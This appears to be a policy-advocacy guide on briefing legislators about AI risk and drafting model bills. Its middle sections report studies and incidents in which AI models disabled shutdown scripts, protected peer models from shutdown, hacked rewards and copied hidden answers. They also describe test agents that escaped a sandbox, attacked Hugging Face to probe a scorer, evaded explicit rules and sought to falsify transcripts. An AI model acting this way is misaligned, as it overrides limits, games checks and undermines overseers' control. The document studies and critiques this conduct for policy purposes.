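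Most staff know AI as a chatbot, which does nothing until somebody types. On that view, AI is a tool, the user is responsible for what it does, and a law aimed at developers makes no sense.

The reply is that companies are also building agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Hugging Face breach strongly supports this, because the models attacked the company during a test without any user telling them to.

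Advocates often go further and say that AI systems have goals of their own, such as staying switched on. The evidence for that is more mixed. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), from the non-profit Palisade Research, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on, and the researchers couldn't say why. A reader of their post rewrote the instructions so that allowing the shutdown counted as success, and the models then complied in nearly every run. This suggests they were trying to finish their work rather than to survive.

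*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when the same team later tested 13 models, most of the results for 12 of them could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also questions whether resistance in some laboratory tests implies resistance that leads to catastrophe. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, however, reports that all eight models in another study sometimes protected a different AI system from shutdown without being told to.

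A memo doesn't need to settle whether an AI agent has anything like a wish to survive, and it will be easier to defend if it leaves that question open. An agent that breaks into another company to finish its task is enough of a problem either way.

### Checking the volunteer's sheet

Torres gives a source and a date for most incidents in the leave-behind, so it is easy to check. Some of the claims don't match their sources.

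The most serious mismatch is in the entry on shutdown. Torres writes that OpenAI's most capable model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests, even when researchers had explicitly told it to allow shutdown. That figure comes from the runs without the instruction. With the instruction, the same model, o3, sabotaged 7 runs in 100, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 414*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Futurism also reported the two rates separately at the time. In addition, o3 was OpenAI's most capable model in mid-2025, but no longer in April 2026, when Torres last updated the sheet.

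A careful advocate could have made the same point with better evidence from the published version of the research, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The memo should also mention that behaviour varied a great deal between models and with the wording of the instructions.

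Torres's card also states that AI's creators understand "~3%" of how it works. The figure comes from a casual remark Amodei made in the June 2024 podcast. The host asked him whether research into the insides of AI models would solve the problem of not knowing how they work. Amodei said he wouldn't say "solve", then added, "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work." He explained that researchers could find some concepts inside a model, but not how they combine to produce its behaviour.

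The 3 per cent figure can't be a measurement, because understanding has no unit. García Martínez quoted the remark in full in 2025, including "maybe" and "like". The card later omitted both words, along with Amodei's name and the date. Amodei has since written a version without a number, which is easier to check and harder to dispute: "we do not understand how our own AI creations work."

The "140+ congressional briefings" from which Torres draws lessons were García Martínez's briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff. The mistake is understandable, because ControlAI has separately briefed members of Congress and their staff, but an advocate who repeats the line in Washington may be asked which offices took part. The card's claim that one in three took a public stance comes from her first 70 briefings.

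There are smaller slips of the same kind. The first page of the leave-behind attributes the estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe to Amodei alone, but the last page attributes it to "the CEOs building these systems". The card says that experts disagree about the size and timing of the risk but not its existence, and it gives 10 per cent as the lowest estimate, though some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, put the risk far lower. Torres credits the study of models protecting each other to the journal *Science*, but it is easiest to find in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine learning conference.

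These errors don't suggest dishonesty. People shorten a claim each time they copy it, and they drop the qualifications first. But the errors all make the case look stronger than it is, and a staffer who finds two of them may reasonably stop believing the rest of the memo. To catch them, someone should open the original source for every number and note who measured it, when and under what conditions. A second person should then compare the memo with those notes. Checking a four-page memo this way might take an afternoon.

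### One entry, before and after

The first version below condenses several of Torres's lines into the kind of entry that an advocate in a hurry might write.

A FAQ memo can answer the claim that "AI is just a tool" by explaining that companies are building agents with their own goals. OpenAI's best model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79% of tests, even when told not to, and its creators understand only 3% of how it works.

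The original has a scolding tone, cites no sources, repeats two of the errors and contains no request. The rewrite keeps the same point but starts from a question a member might really ask.

> **Isn't AI just a tool that does what its user tells it?** AI systems don't always do what they're told. Some now work through long tasks with little supervision, and they can do harmful things that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Fortune reported on 30 July that one agent was outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. Laboratory tests offer similar but less clear evidence. Schlatter and colleagues, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2026), found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction not to. Results varied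 widely between models, and other researchers dispute how much they show. **We are asking the Congresswoman to write to each leading developer** to find out how quickly it would notice that a model had left its test environment, and whom it would tell.

The new entry is about four times as long as the old one. A page has room for perhaps three entries of that length, so the advocate has to remember which questions the office asked.

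## Answering the question "Why not just program the right goals?"

Legislators or staff who accept that AI systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for may well ask why companies don't just program them to behave. It's a sensible question, because most software works that way. A bank's website blocks withdrawals larger than the account balance because a programmer wrote a rule comparing the two numbers. If the rule is wrong, a programmer can find the line and correct it.

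Some legislators assume that AI is programmed like other software. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a House member in February 2025 and found that the member didn't know people can't simply read a language model to see how it works. ControlAI's slogan, "grown, not built", contradicts that assumption but doesn't explain why it is wrong.

### How behaviour gets into a language model

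A language model consists of a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets the parameters in stages. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described most of these stages in his *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, with ChatGPT as his main example.

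Training starts with predicting text. Given the word "Happy", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word was "birthday", the training program nudges the parameters to make "birthday" slightly more likely. ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters and was trained this way on several hundred billion words.

The model picks up facts and grammar from its training text, but also ways of behaving, because the people who wrote the text were trying to persuade, sell or flirt. Russell's example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist at great length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. No engineer had written an instruction to do this that Microsoft could delete, so the company limited conversations to five prompts instead.

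Developers next train the model on example conversations. Paid people write these in pairs, one playing the user and the other the machine, and the model learns to imitate the machine's side. Thousands of people then rank the model's answers for qualities such as accuracy and politeness. The system learns from these rankings to predict how good an answer is, and training makes the model more likely to give highly rated answers.

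Developers can also use written principles at this point. Anthropic's Claude ranks and criticises its own answers against a list of principles in English, which reduces the need for human raters. Russell cautioned that the machine's rankings are not guaranteed to match those people would give.

Newer models also practise on tasks that a computer can mark. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how this works for programming. The model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault. Hidden tests then check its fix. If the tests pass, training makes the steps that led to the fix more likely. No person has to judge the work, so developers can repeat the process on a very large scale.

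### What an engineer can and can't edit

Every stage of training adjusts the same parameters. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, described them to a Senate forum as "trillions of fractional numbers" (*Written statement*, 2023). The finished model contains no written instruction such as "be honest" or "pass the test", and nobody knows which numbers to change to make it honest.

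A staffer who programs may correctly object that the reward is code. Engineers can rewrite it, just as they can change the training text, the ratings and the principles. But the reward determines which behaviour training makes more likely, and the finished model doesn't use it to decide how to act.

Developers can also give a model written instructions each time somebody uses it. These are the closest thing to a stated goal, but the model processes them as more text, and what it does with them depends on its training. Developers can add filters that block certain outputs, but these don't change the model itself.

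### Stating, measuring and learning a goal

Even if engineers could write a goal directly into a model, they would still have to specify exactly what they wanted. Legislative staff know how hard this is, since a tax law can run to hundreds of pages and accountants still find arrangements its drafters never considered. An instruction like "Fix this fault" leaves out many requirements, such as not breaking anything else and stopping if the fault can't be fixed.

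A separate problem is that a computer can't directly score "good software" or "a truthful answer", so developers reward something it can score, such as passed tests or high ratings. Researchers call it reward misspecification if the measure fails to capture the aim, and reward hacking when a model exploits the difference. People do this too. A hospital paid for short waits can meet its target by moving patients into a second queue.

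Even with an accurate reward, a system can learn the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises an experiment in which agents trained on a video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to head right, and when researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys, although they could use only half. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

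*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that produced the same failure in language models. The researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, so picking A earned the same reward as picking the correct answer, and the models learned to choose by position. The researchers created this ambiguity on purpose, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial training.

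### A coding agent that passes the tests

A hypothetical example shows how these problems fit together. A developer trains a coding agent on 100 tasks and gives it one point each time the tests pass. The agent can repair 90 per cent of the faults in the 80 easy tasks, but only 10 per cent in the 20 hard ones. During training, it finds some finished repairs that the developer accidentally left on the computer. Copying them is a shortcut that makes the tests pass in 60 per cent of the hard tasks.

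| What the agent does | Score | Faults it repaired itself |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on everything | 72 + 2 = 74 | 74 |
| Uses the shortcut on the hard tasks | 72 + 12 = 84 | 72 |

The developer sees the score rise by ten points while the agent's own work gets slightly worse. On a hard task, the shortcut earns 0.6 points on average and honest work earns 0.1, so training favours the shortcut even though nobody programmed the agent to cheat.

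The developer can fight back with an audit that takes away a point, instead of awarding one, whenever it catches a copied answer. If the audit catches half of them, the shortcut's average reward falls below that of honest work:

0.6 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0

If it catches only 30 per cent, cheating still pays better:

0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24

The break-even point is about 42 per cent. Developers can therefore reduce reward hacking if they can detect it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that were easy to cheat on and found that a language model acting as judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cheating, which gives some grounds for optimism. Extra hidden tests improved detection only a little. They also saw explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents.

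Researchers can measure the problem by scoring a model's work with two different checks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four open models on 1,461 programming problems, rewarded them using a check with known weaknesses, and used a stricter check only for auditing. In the invented example, the weaker check would give 84 and the stricter one 72.

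Now suppose the developer removes every leaked answer, so that only a real repair can pass. The agent could still have learned either "repair the fault" or "make the tests pass", because both goals earn the same reward on every training task. The difference appears when a customer's project contains a faulty test. An agent that learned to repair faults would report the bad test, while one that learned to pass tests might damage working software to pass it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that observers may be unable to tell two goals apart during training, even though the goals lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

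### Evidence from coding tests and the Hugging Face breach

Gui tested what real coding models do when they can't look up the answer. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 hard repairs from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui cut off the internet and removed later versions of the code, which would have contained the repairs. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui did not count ordinary browsing of a project's history or remembering a repair from training as cheating.

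Gui thinks the models learned this habit from training tasks that leaked their answers, as in the invented example. That is plausible, but Gui observed finished models without changing their training, so the study can't establish the cause. Gui also chose tasks difficult enough to provoke the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday programming.

In the Hugging Face breach, the agents had a written rule and got round it. The most detailed independent account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one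 another.

OpenAI had set the agents a security exercise. Each had to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of characters as proof. The instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The exercise's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way.

Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the correct strings without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't actually running that check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

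This is strong evidence that stating a rule clearly doesn't ensure that a model follows it, since the agents discussed the rule extensively and went to great lengths to evade it. METR's finding about motive is less certain, because the investigators couldn't run the main model and relied heavily on AI that made mistakes when reading the transcripts. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise.

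METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports one clue from OpenAI's technical report. In an earlier training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library instead copied a hidden reference program, and it received a reward because the answer was correct. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the breach a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. That describes the behaviour well, but one case of rewarded cheating can't establish what caused it. The impossible tasks probably contributed, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain why they took orders from each other.

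To settle the cause, investigators would need to search the training data for similar incidents. The Decoder reports that METR would also like experiments that leave out parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Only the developer, or someone with its help, can do that.

### What training on written values achieves

Developers do write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude and OpenAI a Model Spec, and both companies use these documents in training. The results are good in most ordinary use. Russell told senators that training on human ratings had reduced ChatGPT's racist remarks and help with weapons but hadn't eliminated them. Gui found that models rarely tried to cheat on easy problems.

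The breach offers some evidence that such training has an effect. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents objected to tasks on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. The article adds that the main model was in a research setting with limited protections. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That should reassure customers, but being able to detect an attack doesn't mean the model has been trained not to attempt one.

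Researchers also report progress on particular failures. One method rewards each correct step of reasoning as well as the final answer, so that errors show up earlier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and that it doesn't show the method can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The experiments it reviews also haven't established that training on written principles works for long tasks.

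There may be simpler improvements too. In its account of the breach, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The coding agent in the invented example faces such a task, because it scores nothing for admitting that it can't repair a fault. Partial credit for admitting this would reward honesty, though too much credit would teach the agent to give up.

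Advocates shouldn't claim that any of this proves AI systems have secret, lasting goals. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. METR later found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, but in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

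There is also no proof that today's methods must fail on more capable systems. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, yet it reports that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour. Developers who promise that the next model will keep its values, and advocates who promise that it won't, are therefore both going beyond the evidence.

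### Is AI "grown, not built"?

García Martínez takes the phrase from *The Compendium*, a 2024 essay by Connor Leahy and others. The phrase accurately describes the model itself. Bourgon's statement quotes a similar comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, who said researchers designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution."

The phrase is less accurate about everything around the model. Engineers build the software that lets an agent run commands and the barriers meant to contain it. They also choose the training text, the principles and the rewards. In the invented example, the agent cheats because somebody made the ordinary, avoidable mistake of leaving the answers on the computer.

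"Grown" can therefore make a system's behavior sound outside its developer's control, which is an awkward impression to give a legislator when asking them to regulate developers. The word may also suggest that the system is alive. García Martínez has found that some people think a system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme, and a biological metaphor won't help to correct them.

"Trained, not programmed" would be a better slogan. It makes the same contrast with ordinary software, and most people accept that whoever trains a dog is partly responsible for what it does. Either phrase still needs an example after it.

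### The answer at three lengths

In conversation, two sentences are enough to begin with:

> Nobody can type a goal into these systems, so companies train them by rewarding good results. Sometimes the systems learn to get the reward without doing the job. In July, OpenAI told its models to solve a security test using a particular method, but hundreds of them attacked another company instead, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

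The memo version adds a source, a concession and a request that one office can carry out. It is 120 words long, including the question:

> **Why not just program the right goals?** Developers write down the values they want, but they can't program those values directly into an AI model. They train the model by rewarding results, and it can learn to earn the reward without doing the job. In July 2026 OpenAI told its agents to solve security tests by one method only. About 700 of the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that investigated, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. Training models on written values works well in everyday use, but researchers haven't established how reliable it is on long or hard tasks. Could the Senator ask each developer how often its models cheat in training?

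An aide with technical training will probably reply that developers should fix the reward. The answer should agree with as much of that as is true:

Developers do write objectives. In the later stages of training, they adjust the model's parameters to increase its average reward over a set of tasks. But the objective may leave out something you care about, and the reward may be a stand-in, as when passing tests stands in for repairing software. The reward also measures behaviour only on the training tasks, so two policies that score the same on all of them may act differently on the next one. Better tests and audits help with the stand-in, more varied tasks make it harder to learn the wrong goal, and training on written principles helps too. But when Gui gave coding models hard problems and removed the answers, nearly all of the models went looking for them. OpenAI's agents had an explicit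 rule about which method to use, and METR found that they discussed it at length and tried to get round it. We don't know how much of this comes from the rewards. METR's investigation didn't cover training, and finding out would mean training models with and without the suspect tasks. We also don't know whether the problem will shrink or grow as models improve. The developers are in the best position to find out, so we'd like them to report how often their models cheat in training and whether the rate falls after they repair the tasks.

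## Drafting a model bill

An office can write to developers to ask how often their models cheat, but making them answer requires a law. Staff often asked Akash for the text of his licensing proposal.

### Why offices ask for text

A proposal for licensing leaves most of the hard questions open, such as which companies need a licence, who issues it, and what happens to a company that trains a model without one. Staff can object to a number or clause in a draft much more quickly than they can come up with one. Green-Lowe calls CAIP's model bill a proof of concept because it gives policymakers something concrete to improve.

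He contrasts it with what senators had produced. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023 and, by his account, had still not turned it into a bill in spring 2025. Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a two-page framework in April 2024 and introduced a bill that December. Those eight months show how slowly an outline can become a bill, but they are a poor measure of drafting time because the senators' staff had plenty of other work.

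The exact legal wording matters less than an advocate might expect, because Congress employs non-partisan lawyers to put members' ideas into legal form, and they will probably rewrite an outsider's text. The decisions behind the wording save the office time, so the draft needs a plain explanation of each section. CAIP published such an explanation with both editions of its bill. British backbenchers get less drafting help. Parliamentary clerks advise them on form, but members normally have to find someone else to write the bill.

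### Findings and definitions

Many American bills open with findings, which state why Congress is acting and can guide a court if a later provision is unclear. The drafter has to choose which dangers to name. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, acknowledges AI's benefits and warns that bad actors could misuse it. Findings cause trouble if they are narrower than the rest of the bill. If they mention only misuse, but the bill's audits also test whether a model might escape human control, a developer could argue that Congress never had those tests in mind.

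A bill can define an AI system by how developers made it or by what it could do. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its abilities, as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can defeat or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition won't go out of date when developers change their methods. But before building a system, a company can't easily test whether the system could defeat the army, so ControlAI also had to write rules for earlier stages of development.

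Wrong cross-references are a common mistake in definitions. In ControlAI's published draft, a sentence that should be subsection (2) of section 6 appears as paragraph (c) of subsection (1). Every later subsection is therefore numbered one lower than intended, and three references point to the wrong place. Two of them are in the test for whether an AI system is doing research with "material autonomy", which decides whether a researcher has committed a crime. Parliament's clerks can catch such mistakes before printing a bill, but advocates shouldn't count on it.

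### Who the bill covers

CAIP's 2025 edition exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). A drafter in a hurry might turn that idea into this invented clause:

> This Act applies to any developer that spends $1 billion or more on training an AI model.

A large company could escape the Act without making its model any less powerful. Suppose it owns two smaller companies, A and B. A spends $700 million training a model. B then trains the same model further, using $500 million worth of computing power that the parent company sells it for $200 million. Neither A nor B has spent enough for the Act to apply.

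The repair has to deal with the split between companies, the split between stages of training, and the artificial price:

> (1) This Act applies to a developer once it plans to train an AI model at a cost of $1 billion or more, or once the cost reaches that amount, whichever happens first.
>
> (2) The developer must include in the cost—
>
> (a) spending by any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same owner;
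>
> (b) the cost of any earlier model that the developer or such a company trained and then used as a starting point; and
>
> (c) computing power at its market price, whatever the developer paid for it.

Paragraphs (a) and (b) alone would bring the total to $900 million, and the company would still escape. With paragraph (c), the sum is different:

$700 million + $500 million = $1.2 billion

The new clause still has a gap, because B could start from a model that an unrelated company had trained. A drafter could count the cost of training that model too, but then a university that spent $10,000 adapting a free model might face the same rules as OpenAI. One compromise is to count the unrelated company's training cost only if the further training costs more than, say, $50 million.

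Falling costs are harder to deal with. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now could be matched for $250 million in two years, and the Act would not cover the new one. The bill could let an agency lower the threshold, though legislators may be reluctant to let it decide who has to obey the law.

Some drafters set the limit in calculations instead of dollars. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Companies can't lower a system's operation count by charging each other less, but more efficient training methods would still lower it. The limit is also low. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, which it released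 in 2023.

### Duties and the agency

The main requirement in CAIP's bill is an independent audit of whether a frontier system has adequate safeguards against a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before giving the developer a permit to deploy the system.

Green-Lowe argues for compulsory audits because they would give auditors bargaining power. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but they can limit what the evaluators see because nothing requires them to have an evaluation. He says most evaluators get a preview version of the model and many have to rush. An auditor whose approval the company needs can insist on proper access.

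A lighter duty is for companies to write and publish a safety plan. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state laws, including California's and New York's, are converging on this approach. It costs companies less but relies on them to write a good plan.

Drafters can also apply a duty at the wrong stage of a model's development. A permit for deployment doesn't prevent harm from a model that a company is still testing, and the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model. CAIP's bill also contains emergency powers and security standards for data centres, which could apply before deployment. If an office copied only the audit section, its bill would still not address harm from models in testing.

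CAIP included the bill's hardware rules, such as customer checks at data centres and sales reports from chip wholesalers, mostly so that the government would know who was accumulating chips and what they planned to do with them.

Any of these duties needs an agency to supervise it. A new agency can concentrate on AI, but it takes time to set up, and many legislators dislike creating agencies. An existing agency can start sooner but has other priorities. Lieu's Kill Switch Act relies on the Department of Homeland Security, and ControlAI would give most powers to the Home Secretary. Senator Sanders wants a new agency, which would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

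Drafters can easily give an agency technical duties and forget that it has to hire people who can perform them. An engineer who can judge an audit of a frontier model can earn far more at the company that built the model than at the agency. CAIP's bill includes special powers to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them closer to the market rate.

### Enforcement and emergency powers

Penalties can be civil or criminal and can fall on companies or individuals. Drafters sometimes set a large fine without saying how to count violations. If a report arrives 30 days late, a fine of $1 million per violation could total $1 million, or $30 million if each day counts separately. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill on testing advanced AI avoids this ambiguity by setting a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Even a $30 million fine would worry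 a company that spends $1 billion training a model less than losing permission to release it.

Enforcement clauses can also cite the wrong provision. Section 20 of ControlAI's draft sets a fine for breaching section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to keep an assessment up to date. ControlAI evidently meant section 13(9), which makes it an offence for a developer to fail to take precautions.

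The emergency powers in CAIP's model bill would let the government act at once if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping control. Green-Lowe worries that without them officials might do too little, because they would first have to work out what the law allowed, or too much, such as nationalising the whole industry over a small threat. The powers are meant for emergencies that last days or weeks. He accepts that they wouldn't help if an AI system took over within hours, and that Congress could pass an ordinary law if the danger grew slowly.

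The drafter must decide how long emergency powers last and who can extend them. Neil Chilson, who criticised the 2024 edition, put the limit at six months. In a letter to the editor of *Reason*, Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Stating the power and its time limit in the same clause would make such disputes less likely. The 2025 edition also provides compensation for innocent parties, such as a company that has to switch off a harmless system during an emergency.

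### Liability, preemption and funding

A liability section sets out who can sue after something goes wrong. CAIP's bill lets the federal government sue on the public's behalf when an AI model creates a major security risk. Groups of people can also sue, but only if they have suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. This threshold is separate from the $1 billion in training costs that brings a developer under the bill.

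CAIP's bill sets a very high threshold for private suits of $1 billion in combined losses. If an AI system disabled 25 hospitals and each lost $40 million, they could sue together, but 24 hospitals with the same losses could not sue under this section. The bill also makes liability joint and several, so victims can recover the full amount from any company that shares the blame. Without that rule, a developer might leave the risky work to a small partner that could not pay the damages.

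A drafter who sets a high threshold should state in the bill what happens to claims below it. If the bill doesn't address those claims, a developer could argue that Congress meant to replace the ordinary right to sue under state law, and the 24 hospitals might be worse off than before.

Preemption raises the same question about state regulation. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can stop them from adding anything, as Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act originally would have. Vague wording is the usual danger. A clause that displaced every state law "relating to artificial intelligence" might also remove a state's rules on deepfake fraud.

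Funding comes last in many bills and drafters often neglect it. After Congress authorises spending, it still has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. If advocates win only the authorisation, the agency can have a long list of duties and almost no staff. The bill could instead charge developers fees, but the agency would then depend on the companies it regulates.

In the House of Commons, a bill that needs new public spending also needs a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. ControlAI's draft requires inspections, registers and six-monthly exercises but has no funding clause. Even if MPs supported the bill at second reading, ministers could hold it up by refusing to propose the resolution.

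### CAIP's two editions

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had posted its bill by March 2024 (*Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024). It tied the bill to part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department. CAIP formally launched the bill on 9 April. According to CAIP's *Release* (2024), the bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, sort AI systems by risk, and make some violations criminal.

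The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited legislators' offices to use any part of it and offered help in adapting it. This suits a long bill, since an office that would never support a new agency might still want the whistleblower protections. Borrowing in parts also makes the model's influence hard to trace.

The April 2025 edition moved the first assessment of a model from the government to private auditors. Green-Lowe called this version more Republican-friendly because it relied less on bureaucracy and administrative law. CAIP also left criminal liability and whistleblower protection out of its published list of key provisions, though both had been on the 2024 list.

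The change was smaller than it sounds, because a federal office could still reject an audit and refuse a permit. A Republican who objected to government licensing would have objected to both editions for much the same reason. Private auditors may also be lenient if the developers they audit choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments from banks that paid for the ratings. CAIP proposed having government experts check the auditors' work, which requires some of the bureaucracy that the new edition was supposed to avoid.

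No member of Congress is known to have introduced either edition. The LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) quotes a press report that the bill had no congressional sponsors at launch. By July, CAIP was promoting a narrower plan on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) attributes the change to the election and the short congressional calendar. The second edition had little time to find a sponsor before CAIP closed, so its failure is weak evidence about whether private auditors appeal to Republicans.

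The bill did give people something specific to argue about. Zvi (2024), in *RTFB*, welcomed having "a concrete actual model bill", and Chilson attacked its emergency powers. Green-Lowe also reports that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills. Writing a complete bill probably made CAIP better at suggesting edits, but he doesn't say that any of those offices borrowed from the model bill.

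### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI's bill got further than CAIP's because it had a sponsor. Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate it. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed.

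Because nobody has yet built superintelligence, most of the immediate effects would come from the rules on what the bill calls precursors:

- **Computing power.** The Home Secretary could require major suppliers to record who uses their AI computing power, how much they use, and what for.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to break into computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology.
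- **Automated AI research.** The bill would ban the development of AI systems that carry out AI research largely on their own.

These rules go further than the bill's title suggests. Section 7 treats any activity designed to materially improve one of the dangerous skills as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. If a security company trained an AI agent to break into networks so that it could find its customers' weaknesses before criminals did, its managers might be committing an offence that carries a life sentence. ControlAI may want that result, since such an agent would be dangerous if it escaped or was stolen. But an MP who has agreed to ban superintelligence may not expect it, and ControlAI should explain it to them before the company does.

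In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop using a system for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule. The offences cover only work carried out in the UK, and a developer could avoid them by moving the work abroad, so the bill also requires ministers to seek an international ban and to hold at least two ministerial meetings a year.

The government never supported the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures instead. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government said a ban was not the right approach. The letter is still a better sign of commitment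 than ControlAI's original statement, because it asked the prime minister to support a particular law.

The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it was unlikely to get much further without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also says private members' bills very rarely become law.

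This is because the Commons debates these bills on a limited number of Fridays, and the first few bills usually take up the whole day. If time runs out, any remaining bill can advance only if no MP objects. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) records MPs calling out "Object" to one bill after another, which postponed each to a Friday two months later. Private members' bills in the Lords don't necessarily do better. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading for an earlier AI bill. The government has often helped the private members' bills that succeed, as it did by finding extra time for the bill that became the Abortion Act 1967.

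A bill can also put pressure on ministers, but it is too early to judge whether Sobel's has. At the end of November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and called for an international agreement on safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his proposed guardrails, which include prompt incident reporting and independent checks but no ban on superintelligence. But he had also recently spoken to the AI Security Institute and the heads of two AI companies, so Sobel's bill should not get much of the credit.

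### A broader package from Obernolte and Trahan

CAIP and ControlAI each wrote a bill around one main remedy, but Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft covered much more. Press accounts that appear to describe it, such as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, mention independent audits of frontier developers and a penalty of $1 million per violation. ArcaMax reports that the bill would also give a permanent legal basis to the government's AI standards centre and to a national programme that provides researchers with computing power. The draft also had provisions on education and the workforce.

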